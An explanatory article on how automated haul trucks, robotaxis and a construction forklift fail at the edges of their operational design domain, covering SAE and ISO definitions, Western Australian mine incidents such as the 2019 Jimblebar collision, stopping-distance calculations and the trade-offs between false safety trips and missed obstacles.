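# How automated vehicles fail at the limits of their operating conditions, and how people take over

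## What an operational design domain is and what happens at its edge

In an automated vehicle, a computer system can drive for long stretches with no person steering, braking or watching the road. Mining companies use automated haul trucks to carry ore and waste rock out of open pits, and taxi companies use robotaxis to take passengers through city streets with nobody in the driver's seat. Engineers design each system only for particular places, speeds, weather and traffic, which together make up its operational design domain, or ODD. A vehicle that reaches the edge of its ODD has to stop or pass control to a person, and either step can go wrong.

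In April 2026 Komatsu (2026), a Japanese mining equipment maker, announced its 1,000th automated haul truck of the largest size class, at Nevada Gold Mines in the United States. The company's figure counts every such truck since its first commercial system in 2008, not just those running now. Canadian Mining Journal repeats the company's claim that more than 500 are 930E models. Robotaxis have operated on public roads in San Francisco under a restricted ODD since 2021, as Thieme, Ramos and colleagues note in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023).

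### How the standards define it

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. In its standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association SAE International defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". The conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, or the presence or absence of road features such as clear lane markings. All of them have to hold at once, so a system designed for dry motorways by day is outside its ODD on a dry motorway at night. The manufacturer sets the limits, sometimes for commercial reasons as well as technical ones.

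J3016 covers only roads open to the public, so it applies to a mine only by analogy. Its nearest example is a truck that carries parts from a fenced-off seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along one prescribed route. Similarly, a haul truck's ODD might be limited to the surveyed haul roads, loading areas and dumps of one pit, and require a working radio network and a road surface firm enough for the truck to brake and hold its lane at its set speed.

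The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for writing down an ODD, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It sorts conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environment (weather, light, radio connection) and moving elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Boundaries have to be objective, so a developer whose system can handle only light rain should write "under 2.5 mm an hour". One condition can also depend on another, as when the top speed is 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A plausible robotaxi ODD would combine these conditions, covering the streets of one mapped district, day and night, in no more than light rain, with those top speeds. The numbers are ISO's examples and don't describe an actual fleet.

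ISO distinguishes the ODD from two things that people easily confuse with it. The target operational domain is the place where the vehicle will work, including everything that can happen there. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition will cover every condition that can occur in the target domain. A city will eventually have a flood, a parade or a burst water main that nobody wrote into the specification, so ISO calls for a fallback in the vehicle's design.

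### The driving task, the levels and the fallback

J3016 classifies driving automation by which parts of the driving task a person still does. The driving task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road and make up for whatever the system misses. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task inside its ODD. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising but has to remain ready to drive when the system issues a takeover request (SAE International's term is "request to intervene"). Level 4 systems also handle their own failures and ODD limits, so anyone on board is a passenger. Robotaxis are Level 4, and haul trucks with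 empty cabs are Level 4 by analogy. Level 5 would be the same with no ODD limits. The term "automated driving system" covers only Levels 3 to 5.

The level records what the manufacturer intended. SAE International states that no set of tests could establish it, and that a system does not drop a level because it performs badly. A regulator can therefore learn from a robotaxi's "Level 4" label who is supposed to handle an ODD exit, but not how often the handling works.

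Fallback is the response when a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after its takeover request, though a few seconds may not be enough for a distracted person. The person then drives on or stops the vehicle. A Level 4 system must be able to perform the fallback itself through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ISO defines as one that the automated driving system triggers and executes to reach a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines that condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In one of J3016's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, switches on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and summons help. A stop in the middle of the lane can also satisfy the definition.

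So "minimal" means the least risk available, which may not be low. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a minimal risk condition can carry more risk than society accepts, in which case it is not a safe state. They also argue that a plain stop that ignores the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car braking in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They tested various braking rates and reaction times and, under their assumptions, judged this way of stopping unsafe.

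### Why a vehicle can leave its ODD undetected

SAE International expects every Level 3 and Level 4 system to monitor its own ODD limits and not to operate beyond them. ISO describes a system that compares current conditions with the defined ODD and forecasts an approaching boundary early enough to act. The system then starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, issues a takeover request or switches to a reduced mode, such as a lower speed. However, ISO's standard does not cover the technical requirements for this monitoring, the step at which a system can miss a limit.

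*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that most formal treatments represent the ODD as a region in a space with one axis for each condition. If r is rainfall in millimetres an hour and v is speed in kilometres an hour, the robotaxi above is inside its ODD when r = 0 and v ≤ 70, or when 0 < r < 2.5 and v ≤ 40. Each moment of driving is a point in that space, but the vehicle can test only the point that its sensors report. If the true rainfall is 3 and the measured value is 2, a car at 40 km/h passes the test and keeps driving outside its ODD.

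Some conditions can't be measured directly. For heavy trucks, the important one is road friction. Cameras and laser scanners can detect a wet surface, but grip depends on the contact between tyre and ground, and a vehicle usually has to infer it from how the wheels behave under braking or in a turn. If an ODD requires "adequate friction", the truck may therefore be unable to check that requirement until it is already sliding.

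Other conditions are missing from an ODD because nobody foresaw them. Christensen and colleagues call ODDs approximations of the real world. They argue that the range of a single parameter may be obvious, but that interactions between parameters are almost impossible to define in advance when weather is involved. They therefore build the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition in the ODD gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which is lower the further x is from the recorded condition. The combined score is α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)), and x counts as inside the ODD when α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. The developer sets ζ by deciding how often the monitor may wrongly exclude a condition that belongs in the ODD. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, so its value for trucks and taxis is still unknown. As with any monitor, a stricter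 threshold causes more unnecessary stops but lets fewer vehicles drive on when they should stop.

Whether a vehicle has left its ODD can also depend on how long a condition lasts. In J3016, a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines may use its map or the vehicle ahead to drive through a short stretch where the lines have faded, and it issues a takeover request only if the gap lasts. An ODD under the ISO rules might similarly allow two minutes of heavy rain. Such brief conditions need not count as an ODD exit, because under J3016 the automated driving system determines when a change calls for fallback, though a system that underestimates the change will not start the fallback.

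The boundary can move during a trip. Brettin and colleagues describe a proposal by Colwell and colleagues that would restrict a vehicle to a smaller part of its original ODD when a failed sensor shortens its detection range. The vehicle has to detect the fault before it can apply the tighter limit. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, similarly conclude from an air traffic control example that the edge of an ODD can be hard to detect and that how to validate an ODD remains an open research question.

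### Four failures and four receivers of control

A missed limit occurs when a vehicle keeps driving even though conditions are outside its ODD. A simple example is a haul truck that keeps its dry-road speed on a slippery ramp.

The opposite error is the false safety trip. A safety trip occurs when a protective function stops the vehicle or brakes hard, for example because it detects an obstacle or loses a radio signal. The trip is false if there is no hazard. J3016 gives a harmless example, in which a driverless vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over but turns out to be an empty bag.

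A vehicle's route is unrecoverable if neither the automated driving system nor remote help can get the vehicle moving again, so someone has to travel to it. In June 2022, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. That September, another stopped on streetcar tracks and held up a streetcar with 140 passengers for seven minutes. Thieme and colleagues, who describe both incidents, stress that they happened inside the vehicles' ODD. Trouble is common at the edge of the ODD, but a vehicle can also get stuck well within it.

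Finally, a takeover fails when control, or a driving decision, passes to a person too late, without the information the person needs, or not at all. The first recorded pedestrian death involving a car with an automated driving system, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, involved a failed takeover. According to Thieme and colleagues, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but neither predicted her path correctly nor slowed down. The design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in after such a failure, but she was looking at her phone and did not take over.

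Who helps or takes over depends on the vehicle. A driver in the seat can feel the road and use the pedals immediately, but may have stopped paying attention. A remote assistant gives the automated driving system information or advice, such as a new path or confirmation that an object is harmless, while the system continues to steer and brake. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time over a radio link, which requires a much better connection than giving advice does. J3016 does not count remote driving as driving automation. The last resort is a recovery crew, who must travel to the vehicle to drive, restart or tow it. They need no video link, but they work close to a vehicle that may still be able to move.

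An automated car that meets roadworks can leave and re-enter its operational design domain within a few minutes. Brettin and colleagues describe four steps when this goes smoothly: the car reaches a construction site it cannot drive through, it calls a remote operator, the operator guides it through, and the automated driving system resumes at the far end. In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat would get a takeover request instead.

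Now suppose the roadworks began that morning and are not on the car's map. The system fails to recognise the cones as the edge of its ODD and drives in, which is a missed limit. A loose plastic sheet blows across the lane and the car brakes hard, which is a false safety trip. A remote assistant checks the camera view, confirms the sheet is harmless and sends a path around it. The car follows the path until an excavator blocks the way ahead and a lorry closes the gap behind. If the operator has no remote driving, or a remote driver cannot find a way out either, the car is on an unrecoverable route and a crew sets off. If a crew member gets in and releases the brake before the automated driving system has disengaged, the takeover also fails.

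It is not clear whether those roadworks lie inside the ODD. J3016 has an almost identical example, in which a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks "within its ODD" and a remote assistant sends it a new path. Brettin and colleagues doubt that such a vehicle is still within its ODD, since a system that cannot get through alone is hardly in conditions it was designed for. This matters because people can count on the system to stop the car properly by itself, for instance if the remote link fails, only when it is inside its ODD.

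## Wet haul roads and an unmarked intersection in Western Australian mines

Roadworks can take a robotaxi out of its ODD without any change to its map. Rain or a water truck can do the same to an automated haul truck by making the haul road slippery within minutes.

### How the truck finds its way

Staff use survey data to map each haul road in the mine's control system as virtual lanes, junctions and turning loops. A controller gives the truck a task, such as driving to a particular excavator, and the system clears a stretch of lane ahead of it, known as the permission line. The truck tracks its position, steers to stay in the lane, and brakes if it strays or detects an obstacle. Manned vehicles in the same area have a screen that shows the trucks and their permission lines, so that drivers can keep out of the way.

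This arrangement depends on the road having enough grip for the speed set in the system, and on people driving nearby knowing where the truck is about to go. The truck can hardly check either condition.

A truck may not detect a slippery surface until it is already sliding. In *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control*, Svensson and Törngren (2021) combined friction estimates from slipping tyres with a camera's rough classification of the road ahead. In their simulations, which were not of haul trucks, neither method worked well alone, but together they came close to the best possible driving.

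Controllers can't see the road surface either. They depend on people in the pit to tell them about road conditions before they can slow the trucks, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024), a review led from the University of Queensland.

### The Jimblebar collision of March 2019

On 16 March 2019 heavy rain fell on Jimblebar, an iron ore mine that BHP runs in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. At about 11 pm an empty automated truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. On impact, the empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded truck at 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt.

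BHP had a procedure for restricting the fleet's speed. The state's mining regulator said in ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* that the company confirmed it had not applied the restriction, because the weather came on suddenly. The limit existed as a written procedure, so the trucks could not respond to it until a person entered the lower speed.

Both published speeds are speeds at impact. The empty truck may have been going faster when it began to slide, so the figures don't show what speed would have been safe that night.

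The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring the mine to keep adequate controls in place until the regulator had finished its investigation and reviewed the mine's systems of work. Andrew Chaplyn, the regulator's director of mines safety, said that control room operators have to make sound decisions and that checking local conditions is critical.

*Another autonomous truck crash*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, attributed the collision to road conditions rather than a fault in the control system. That distinction is less clear than it sounds, because choosing a speed to suit the road is part of driving. At Jimblebar, a person had to choose the speed for the whole fleet, and it rained before they had done so.

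Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite an analysis of Jimblebar's wider record, in which the rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years that spanned the introduction of automated trucks.

### Other trucks that lost traction

Jimblebar was one of several such incidents. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues counted ten losses of traction on wet roads among 53 summaries of automated haul truck incidents that the regulator published for 2010 to 2021.

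In February 2016 a truck approaching an excavator slid on a road that a water truck had just sprayed. It left its lane, steered back and held the lane for about 45 m, then crossed the edge again, which triggered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid another 20 m or so and came to rest about 4 m outside its lane.

A truck on a waste ramp had a worse accident in May 2018. It slid, rotated by about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. The regulator's summary attributes the rollover to the truck sliding from wet ground onto dry ground. A tyre sliding sideways on a slippery surface meets little resistance, but if it suddenly grips, momentum can tip the truck over.

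In February 2020, after rain, one automated truck ran into the back of another on a pit ramp.

The best documented slide occurred in July 2017. An empty truck was going down a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. It began medium braking and slowed to 9 km/h while still in its lane. Then it left the lane, which triggered emergency braking, and slid left until it stopped against a windrow, the bank of earth along the edge of a haul road. The truck stopped nine seconds after the first slip, and it was under emergency braking for the last four. An initial investigation indicated that a water truck had put too much water on the ramp.

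### Stopping on a 7-degree ramp

The shortest distance in which a vehicle can stop on a downhill slope is

d = v² / (2g(μ cos θ − sin θ))

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), θ is the angle of the slope and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The term μ cos θ represents the grip available for braking, and sin θ the pull of gravity down the ramp. The truck's mass cancels out. The formula assumes a straight ramp and full braking from the first instant.

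For this truck, v is 13.1 m/s (47 km/h) and θ is 7 degrees. It needs about 32 m to stop when μ is 0.4 and about 320 m when μ is 0.15.

Both friction values are illustrative, and neither was measured on that ramp. They fall within the range that Tulloch and Stocker (2013), two road safety consultants, use to grade mine roads in their paper *Safe Road System*. They tested 108 road surfaces at 18 mines in Queensland by braking a light vehicle hard from about 35 km/h. On level ground, they class friction above 0.45 as safe for all vehicles and below 0.25 as hazardous for haul trucks. They advise caution at 0.4. A haul truck's tyres may grip differently from those of a light vehicle.

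Grip falls by a little under two-thirds between the two examples, but the stopping distance grows tenfold because the truck is on a slope. Counteracting gravity takes a μ of about 0.12, which leaves about 0.28 to slow the truck in the first case and less than 0.03 in the second. On level ground, the same loss of grip would lengthen the stop only from 22 m to 58 m. If μ falls below about 0.12 on this ramp, the truck can't stop by braking.

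Restricting speed before the trucks reach the wet section would greatly shorten their stopping distance, which depends on the square of speed. At 20 km/h and μ = 0.15, the truck would stop in 58 m instead of 320 m.

The actual slide was much shorter than 320 m. If the truck slowed steadily from 47 to 9 km/h in the first five seconds and from 9 km/h to rest in the last four, it covered about 44 m. Its average deceleration before the emergency braking corresponds to a μ of about 0.34, so the ramp as a whole can't have been as slippery as the second example. This is a rough estimate. For example, if the truck calculated its speed from its wheels' rotation, and the wheels were turning more slowly than the truck was moving, the real speed was higher than 9 km/h and the slide was longer.

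### Whether the truck "operated as designed"

According to the regulator's summary, engineering analysis of the truck's data showed that it "operated as designed". This is plausible in a narrow sense. The truck braked when it lost traction and braked harder when it left its lane, apparently as programmed, and the summary mentions no broken part.

But an analysis of that kind compares the truck with its specification, which may itself be poor. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues comment that emergency braking during a slide may not have been the best response. A tyre shares limited grip between braking and steering. Braking hard enough to lock the wheels leaves almost no grip for steering, so a truck that has just left its lane can hardly steer back. The timings fit their concern. Again assuming it slowed steadily, the truck lost speed at about 2.1 m/s² before the emergency braking and at only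 0.6 m/s² after it, although the last stretch may just have been wetter.

Releasing the brakes to recover steering is also risky, because a truck on a 7-degree ramp then gains more than 4 km/h every second. Braking hard may have been a reasonable choice with the truck down to 9 km/h and a windrow beside it, and the review includes no test of a better one. The earlier decision to start down an overwatered ramp at 47 km/h mattered more.

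The claim that the truck followed its programming can be true but give little reassurance. If the design required a road with adequate grip, the ramp was outside the truck's ODD.

### An intersection that existed only in the control system

A haul truck also can't fully check other vehicles, which can lead to collisions like the one on 16 August 2014. WorkSafe WA, the state's work safety regulator, describes it in *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.

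Automated trucks were hauling waste rock in an open pit on the night shift. A controller directed one of them to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, and staff had released the loop for use. But there were no signs or markings on the ground, and nobody had told the other drivers about it.

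A manned water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know that the truck would turn across his path, and when he realised, he tried to get out of the way. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. At that speed, a truck covers 11 m each second before its brakes take effect. The collision significantly damaged the truck and caused minor injuries to the driver.

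WorkSafe WA listed as a contributory cause inadequate change management in planning roads and assigning them in the control system. It also noted that the cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of that path. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues interpret this as a loss of situation awareness. That interpretation is fair but incomplete, because the driver had only the screen to warn him of a junction he could not see on the ground.

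The screens have contributed to near misses in other ways. In June 2019, a light tower shining at the windscreen impeded a water cart driver's view, and the driver misread a truck's position on the display and stopped 3 m from the truck. In December 2014, a light vehicle driver was looking away from the road at a screen mounted between the front seats and ended up about 4 m from a truck that had made an emergency stop.

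Drivers may also come to rely on the trucks' brakes. In January 2018 the driver of a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed less than 10 m from an automated truck, which had braked for the vehicle. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. The truck might not have been able to stop on a wet road, and they consider it plausible that someone could be killed by relying on a truck to stop in those conditions.

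### The controls, and who has to apply them

*SAFETY*, a 2015 news item in Canadian Mining Journal, also places the water cart collision at Jimblebar. It reports that Western Australia had since approved a code of practice for automated mining. The code took 18 months to develop, so work on it probably began before the collision.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" as a risk. It also lists sliding and skidding, and suggests stopping work or reducing speed in adverse weather. Mines therefore had written guidance on wet roads almost four years before the 2019 collision, but Jimblebar had no way to apply a restriction quickly enough that night.

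In August 2026 WorkSafe WA published a broader code on mine traffic, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026). Inside State Government's *New Code of Practice released for WA mining sector safety* describes it as a response to incidents, near misses and deaths on mine roads generally. For automated trucks, it names overwatered roads that lead to loss of traction, emergency braking and loss of control.

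Under the 2026 code, a mine should have procedures for heavy rain, such as stopping some or all vehicles, lowering speeds or closing areas. The mine should also set out how people report bad conditions, inspect the affected roads and decide when to reopen them. The clause gives no rainfall figure, so each mine has to choose its own trigger.

A trigger based on rain would miss an overwatered ramp on a dry day. Tulloch and Stocker cite an analysis of reported incidents by the Queensland mines inspectorate, in which watering was the primary cause in 46% of cases and rain a factor in 8%. Those figures date from 2010 and are not specific to automated trucks. If a water truck slows for a bend or a climb while its pump runs at the same rate, it puts more water on each square metre, often where vehicles need the most grip. Tulloch and Stocker measured friction falling to an unsafe level on a tight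 curve because of this extra water. They recommend checking how much water each truck delivers and testing the road afterwards, which takes about five minutes per surface.

WorkSafe WA tells water cart operators to spray in patches and to avoid soaking braking areas, slopes and junctions. Tyres can recover their grip on the dry ground between patches. But patch spraying also creates changes from wet to dry like the one in the 2018 rollover, so trucks still need to slow down.

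For new or altered roads, the 2026 code requires a process for managing changes to the traffic system, including risk assessment and communication. In the 2014 collision, that would have meant someone checking, before the control room released the loop, that the junction had signs and that drivers knew about it.

The mine operator has the main legal duty to manage these risks, but the trucks' manufacturers and suppliers also have duties. Under the 2015 code, they should tell the mine how the system performs and what risks remain. Water cart operators, supervisors who inspect the roads, and controllers do much of the daily work.

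The controller's job is the hardest to do from a distance. WorkSafe WA reminds drivers that a posted speed limit is a maximum for ideal conditions and that they should slow down to suit the road. An automated truck has no driver to do this, so the controller has to. One controller, in an interview cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, described looking after 25 trucks on average, and mines are increasingly moving this job to remote centres. When a storm crosses the pit, someone at the mine has to radio that the ramp is wet, and the controller has to lower the speed before the next truck starts down.

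## False safety trips in mines and on work sites

Mines spray their haul roads to keep dust down, so a mine that waters less to protect grip gets more dust. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, describes a workshop where mining industry staff reviewed the hazards of an imaginary mine with automated haul trucks. They said that overwatering can leave pools that trigger a truck's sensors, and that underwatering raises dust that interferes with them.

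When a puddle or a dust cloud triggers a false safety trip, the truck may block the road until someone releases it. A person who releases trucks all day may eventually release one that stopped for a real hazard.

### From laser pulse to restart

Autonomous trucks from Caterpillar, an American equipment maker, detect obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner. According to Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022), the scanner rotates ten times a second while its 64 lasers fire more than a million times a second. It calculates the distance to an object from the time a pulse's reflected light takes to return, and builds a cloud of points from these measurements. At 40 km/h, a truck travels about 1.1 m during each rotation.

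Software then typically groups neighbouring points into an object and follows it over several sweeps to estimate its size, position and speed. A wisp of dust may appear in one sweep and be gone in the next, so a system that waits for three sweeps before reacting will ignore more dust than one that reacts to the first. It will also react 0.2 seconds later, by which time a vehicle moving at 40 km/h will have travelled another 2.2 m.

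The system next compares each tracked object with the planned path, usually with a margin on either side. An object can trigger a trip if it is in the path or seems to be heading there. Todd Pascoe and two colleagues at Curtin University point out in World Safety Journal (2022) that the driver of a manned machine may have no intention of entering a truck's path, yet the system can still predict a collision from the machine's direction and speed. The truck may then make an emergency stop and leave its lane.

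A Caterpillar truck sounds its horn, slows down or stops, depending on the threat. Braking hard on a wet ramp for a hazard that isn't there can make a truck slide.

When a truck stops for an obstacle, someone in the pit has to look for the object and radio the control room, where a controller who cannot see the site overrides the stop. Hassall and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. One person's approval is enough, even if others are working nearby, and someone may enter the area after the check. The controller may also restart the wrong truck if several have stopped. After an override, the truck travels some distance before its obstacle detection fully works again, so people standing closest to it are the least protected.

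Communications stops can end without this check if the truck resumes when the signal returns, which is dangerous for a recovery crew.

### What trucks stop for

Jagath Samaraweera, a commercial consultant at Caterpillar, recalls that with the lidar as the company first bought it, "the trucks would stop nearly 200 times a day for dust". He says they no longer slow down for it. He does not say whether the 200 stops were for one truck or a whole fleet. They would amount to a stop about every six minutes for one truck working 20 hours a day, or about five stops a day for each truck in a fleet of 40.

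He also does not say how often the improved software misses a real object in dust. Any system can avoid stopping for dust by ignoring everything in the cloud, so his claim is not enough to judge the software's performance.

Rocks that fall from a truck's tray can also set off the emergency stop and hold up production until someone goes out to look, according to Aidan Ayres, a mining consultant quoted by Leonida in a late 2019 article for the trade magazine E&MJ. A driver might have steered around the rock and called for a clean-up. Such a stop isn't strictly false, since a large rock can ruin a tyre, but it can last much longer than the hazard warrants. The trucks also can't tell a bank of earth from a tumbleweed or a cow, according to the World Safety Journal article, so people have to check that the path is clear.

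Stops at earth banks, or windrows, are the easiest to mistake for false trips. A truck reversing towards the edge of a dump may correctly stop at a windrow because the map is wrong and its reversing point has been set behind the windrow. The stop can look like a false trip because the windrow is meant to be there. If the controller clears the truck to proceed, it will try to reach that point. Pascoe and his colleagues cite a report from the Western Australian mining regulator of trucks that reversed over waste dumps after people had cleared them to proceed. The remedy is to check where the windrow is and upload a new survey.

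In the Canadian oil sands, the lidar on Caterpillar's trucks registered ruts in soft, snowy roads as obstacles. A truck that stopped there could get stuck, so the developers changed the system to recognise ruts and drive through them. Automated trucks help create the ruts by following the same line on every trip. Leonida reports that Suncor, an oil sands company, worked with its supplier to vary the line.

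Position errors can stop a truck on an empty road. Manned vehicles in the pit report their satellite-based positions, and most control systems halt a truck when another vehicle comes close. If a parked grader's reported position drifts into the lane, the truck stops even though the grader isn't there. The same error could make a vehicle in the lane appear well clear of it. It is therefore reasonable for a system to shut trucks down when it detects a positioning fault, and Hassall and colleagues' participants expected this response.

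A truck also stops if it loses the network, because it can no longer receive instructions or learn where other vehicles are. This counts as a false trip because there may be nothing in the way, but the truck cannot tell. The stopped truck then becomes an obstacle itself. In early 2019, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia, a truck backed into another that had stopped because of a Wi-Fi outage.

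Ayres warns that roads and turning areas narrower than the system requires may trigger stops even when there is no obstacle. Older mines are especially prone to this because they were designed for trucks with drivers.

People and software both adapt to frequent stops. Drivers of light vehicles learn to take corners so that they stay clear of a truck's permission line. Participants in Hassall and colleagues' study thought designers should encourage this habit because it avoids stops and recoveries. The software's adaptation is harder to notice, and it can surprise supervisors. After repeated network outages or obstacle stops on the direct road to the crusher, the software may calculate that a longer road is faster and send trucks that way. False trips can therefore delay trucks even on journeys without a stop.

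### The price of a less sensitive setting

In this example with invented numbers, a fleet works 1,000 truck-hours a day, which is about 42 trucks running around the clock. Its trucks make 0.1 false safety stops per truck-hour, each lasting 10 minutes, and the fleet meets 5 real obstacles a day. Engineers can choose a less sensitive setting that removes 80% of the false stops but misses 10% of the obstacles.

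| Per day | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| False stops | 100 | 20 |
| Stops for real obstacles | 5 | 4.5 |
| Obstacles missed | 0 | 0.5 |
| Truck-hours lost to false stops | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| Share of stops that are for real obstacles | 5% | 18% |

The less sensitive setting gains about 13 truck-hours a day and misses one obstacle every two days, or about 27 truck-hours gained for each miss. That may be a good trade-off if the missed obstacle is a small rock, but it is a terrible one if the obstacle is a light vehicle with two people inside. The fleet would miss about 180 obstacles a year. If only one miss in 100 ended with a truck hitting an occupied vehicle, that would be nearly two such collisions a year.

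This favours the sensitive setting only if the people checking the stops never make a mistake. With that setting, 20 of every 21 stops are false. Hassall and colleagues' participants warned that many false stops may make people complacent, and someone who has found nothing 50 times in a row may look less carefully the next time.

Let p be the share of real obstacles that people wrongly clear under the sensitive setting, and q the share under the less sensitive one. Trucks then drive towards 5p real obstacles a day in the first case and 0.5 + 4.5q in the second. The sensitive setting lets fewer through only if

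p < 0.1 + 0.9q

If people wrongly clear 2% of obstacles when false stops are rare, the sensitive setting loses its advantage once they wrongly clear about 12% with that setting. Hassall and colleagues did not measure either percentage, so it is unclear whether real crews get close to 12%.

Missing an obstacle is also a more severe error than a person wrongly clearing a truck to move, because a truck that never detected the obstacle may hit it at full speed. A wrongly cleared truck starts from rest, though with reduced detection at first. This is a reason to prefer the sensitive setting even when the two errors are equally common.

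The sensitive setting produces a stop every 14 minutes on average, but dust comes in bursts, and a dry wind across one busy road could stop several trucks at once. Controllers would find ten stops in ten minutes harder to check properly than ten spread over two hours. The participants listed alarm floods, distraction and pressure to override a stop among the controller's problems.

A mine can also reduce false trips by suppressing dust, clearing spillage quickly and keeping its maps up to date, without changing the sensitivity.

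### What short stops cost underground

*Real life simulations in target environment as a means to optimize* (Pettersson and Raschperger, 2024) estimates how much production an underground mine loses to short stops. Pettersson works for Epiroc, a Swedish maker of mining equipment, and Raschperger for Combitech, a Swedish technology consultancy. They simulated six automated loaders that carry broken ore from openings called draw points to a crusher.

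The map and routes, the loaders' speeds and the dumping times came from logs of real automated operation, but Pettersson and Raschperger assumed the stops. They set network stops at an average of 96 seconds an hour and stops by the automation system, for example because of position errors or dirt on sensors, at 110 seconds an hour. They say these figures reflect statistics from various autonomous mines, but they do not name the mines or give the number of stops behind the averages. They also assumed that the crusher was always available and that filling a bucket took 40 seconds on average.

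These stops cut ten-hour output from 15,349 to 14,473 tonnes. Network stops accounted for 408 tonnes of the loss and automation stops for 468.

The 96 seconds are an average "for a system with 6 loaders", which could mean 96 seconds for each loader or 96 seconds shared among all six. The first reading fits the tonnages better, because 96 seconds is 2.7% of an hour and network stops reduce output by 2.7%. If the loaders had shared the 96 seconds, the loss would have been about 0.4%. The totals for both kinds of stop also match, with 5.7% of the time and 5.7% of the output lost.

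This close match also means the simulation adds little to its assumptions, since the lost tonnage is essentially the assumed stopping time converted to tonnes. In a real mine, a stopped loader might block others and reduce tonnage further. It might also lose no tonnage if it would otherwise have been queueing, and the simulated loaders each queued about 18 times an hour. Pettersson and Raschperger inserted stops of fixed length at regular intervals and suggest varying them in future work.

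They also simulated a real obstruction, a boulder blocking a draw point. In one version, staff enter the tunnel on foot and the loader there stops work, which reduces production by 3,039 tonnes over the shift. In the other, a remotely driven rock breaker deals with the boulder while the loader works at another draw point, and the loss is 110 tonnes. The comparison is uneven because the first version keeps the loader out of production for the remaining 8 hours and 56 minutes of the shift, while the second assumes the whole disturbance lasts 40 minutes. Still, it shows why a mine would want to clear obstructions without sending anyone in, since closing an area so that people can enter can reduce production far more than the original stop.

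These figures don't apply directly to open-pit trucks, which travel faster on longer roads and face wind and rain. Neither Hassall and colleagues nor the World Safety Journal article gives a stop rate for an open-pit fleet, and Caterpillar's 200 stops a day can't be converted to a rate without the number of trucks.

### Who has to clear the stop

Better measurements are available for a much smaller machine. In *ADAPT*, Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues (2025) describe tests of an automated off-road forklift they built at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology for use on construction sites. It loaded 84 pallets in 303 minutes of automated operation, and people had to intervene 25 times, or just under five times an hour.

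About two-thirds of the interventions followed a warning from the collision avoidance system, which requires a person to clear every potential collision it detects. In rare cases, the warning was correct because a person was in the forklift's way. Many warnings occurred near the boundary of the map, where the system warns at a shorter distance from an obstacle or from the boundary itself. Huemer and colleagues attribute this to the strict safety limits at their test site. The other interventions followed failed attempts to pick up or set down a pallet, or problems with navigation and positioning.

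They also sorted the interventions by the skill they required. An ordinary site worker could handle most of them. After a collision warning, the worker only had to make sure the way ahead was clear and press a button once. About a quarter needed a trained forklift operator, and one, for a satellite positioning failure, needed a robotics engineer.

That one failure accounted for 10 of the 13 minutes of manual control. The other 24 interventions took about 3 minutes altogether, or 7 to 8 seconds each. A site would therefore start with satellite positioning if it wanted to reduce time in manual control, or with collision warnings if it wanted fewer interventions.

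At a mine, those few seconds could easily become 10 minutes, as in the invented fleet example, because someone has to drive to the truck before checking the road. The forklift's intervention rate doesn't apply to a haul truck either, because the forklift moved at no more than 6 km/h on a small site with a safety operator present.

The forklift needed 2.5 interventions an hour in rain and 5.9 in sunshine. In sunny weather, dust triggered the collision avoidance system and direct light made pallets harder to detect. But the rate was almost as high in cloudy weather, at 5.8, so dust and glare can't fully explain the difference. Rain never exceeded 2 mm an hour, and the rainy figure is based on only about four interventions if the reported weather shares refer to time.

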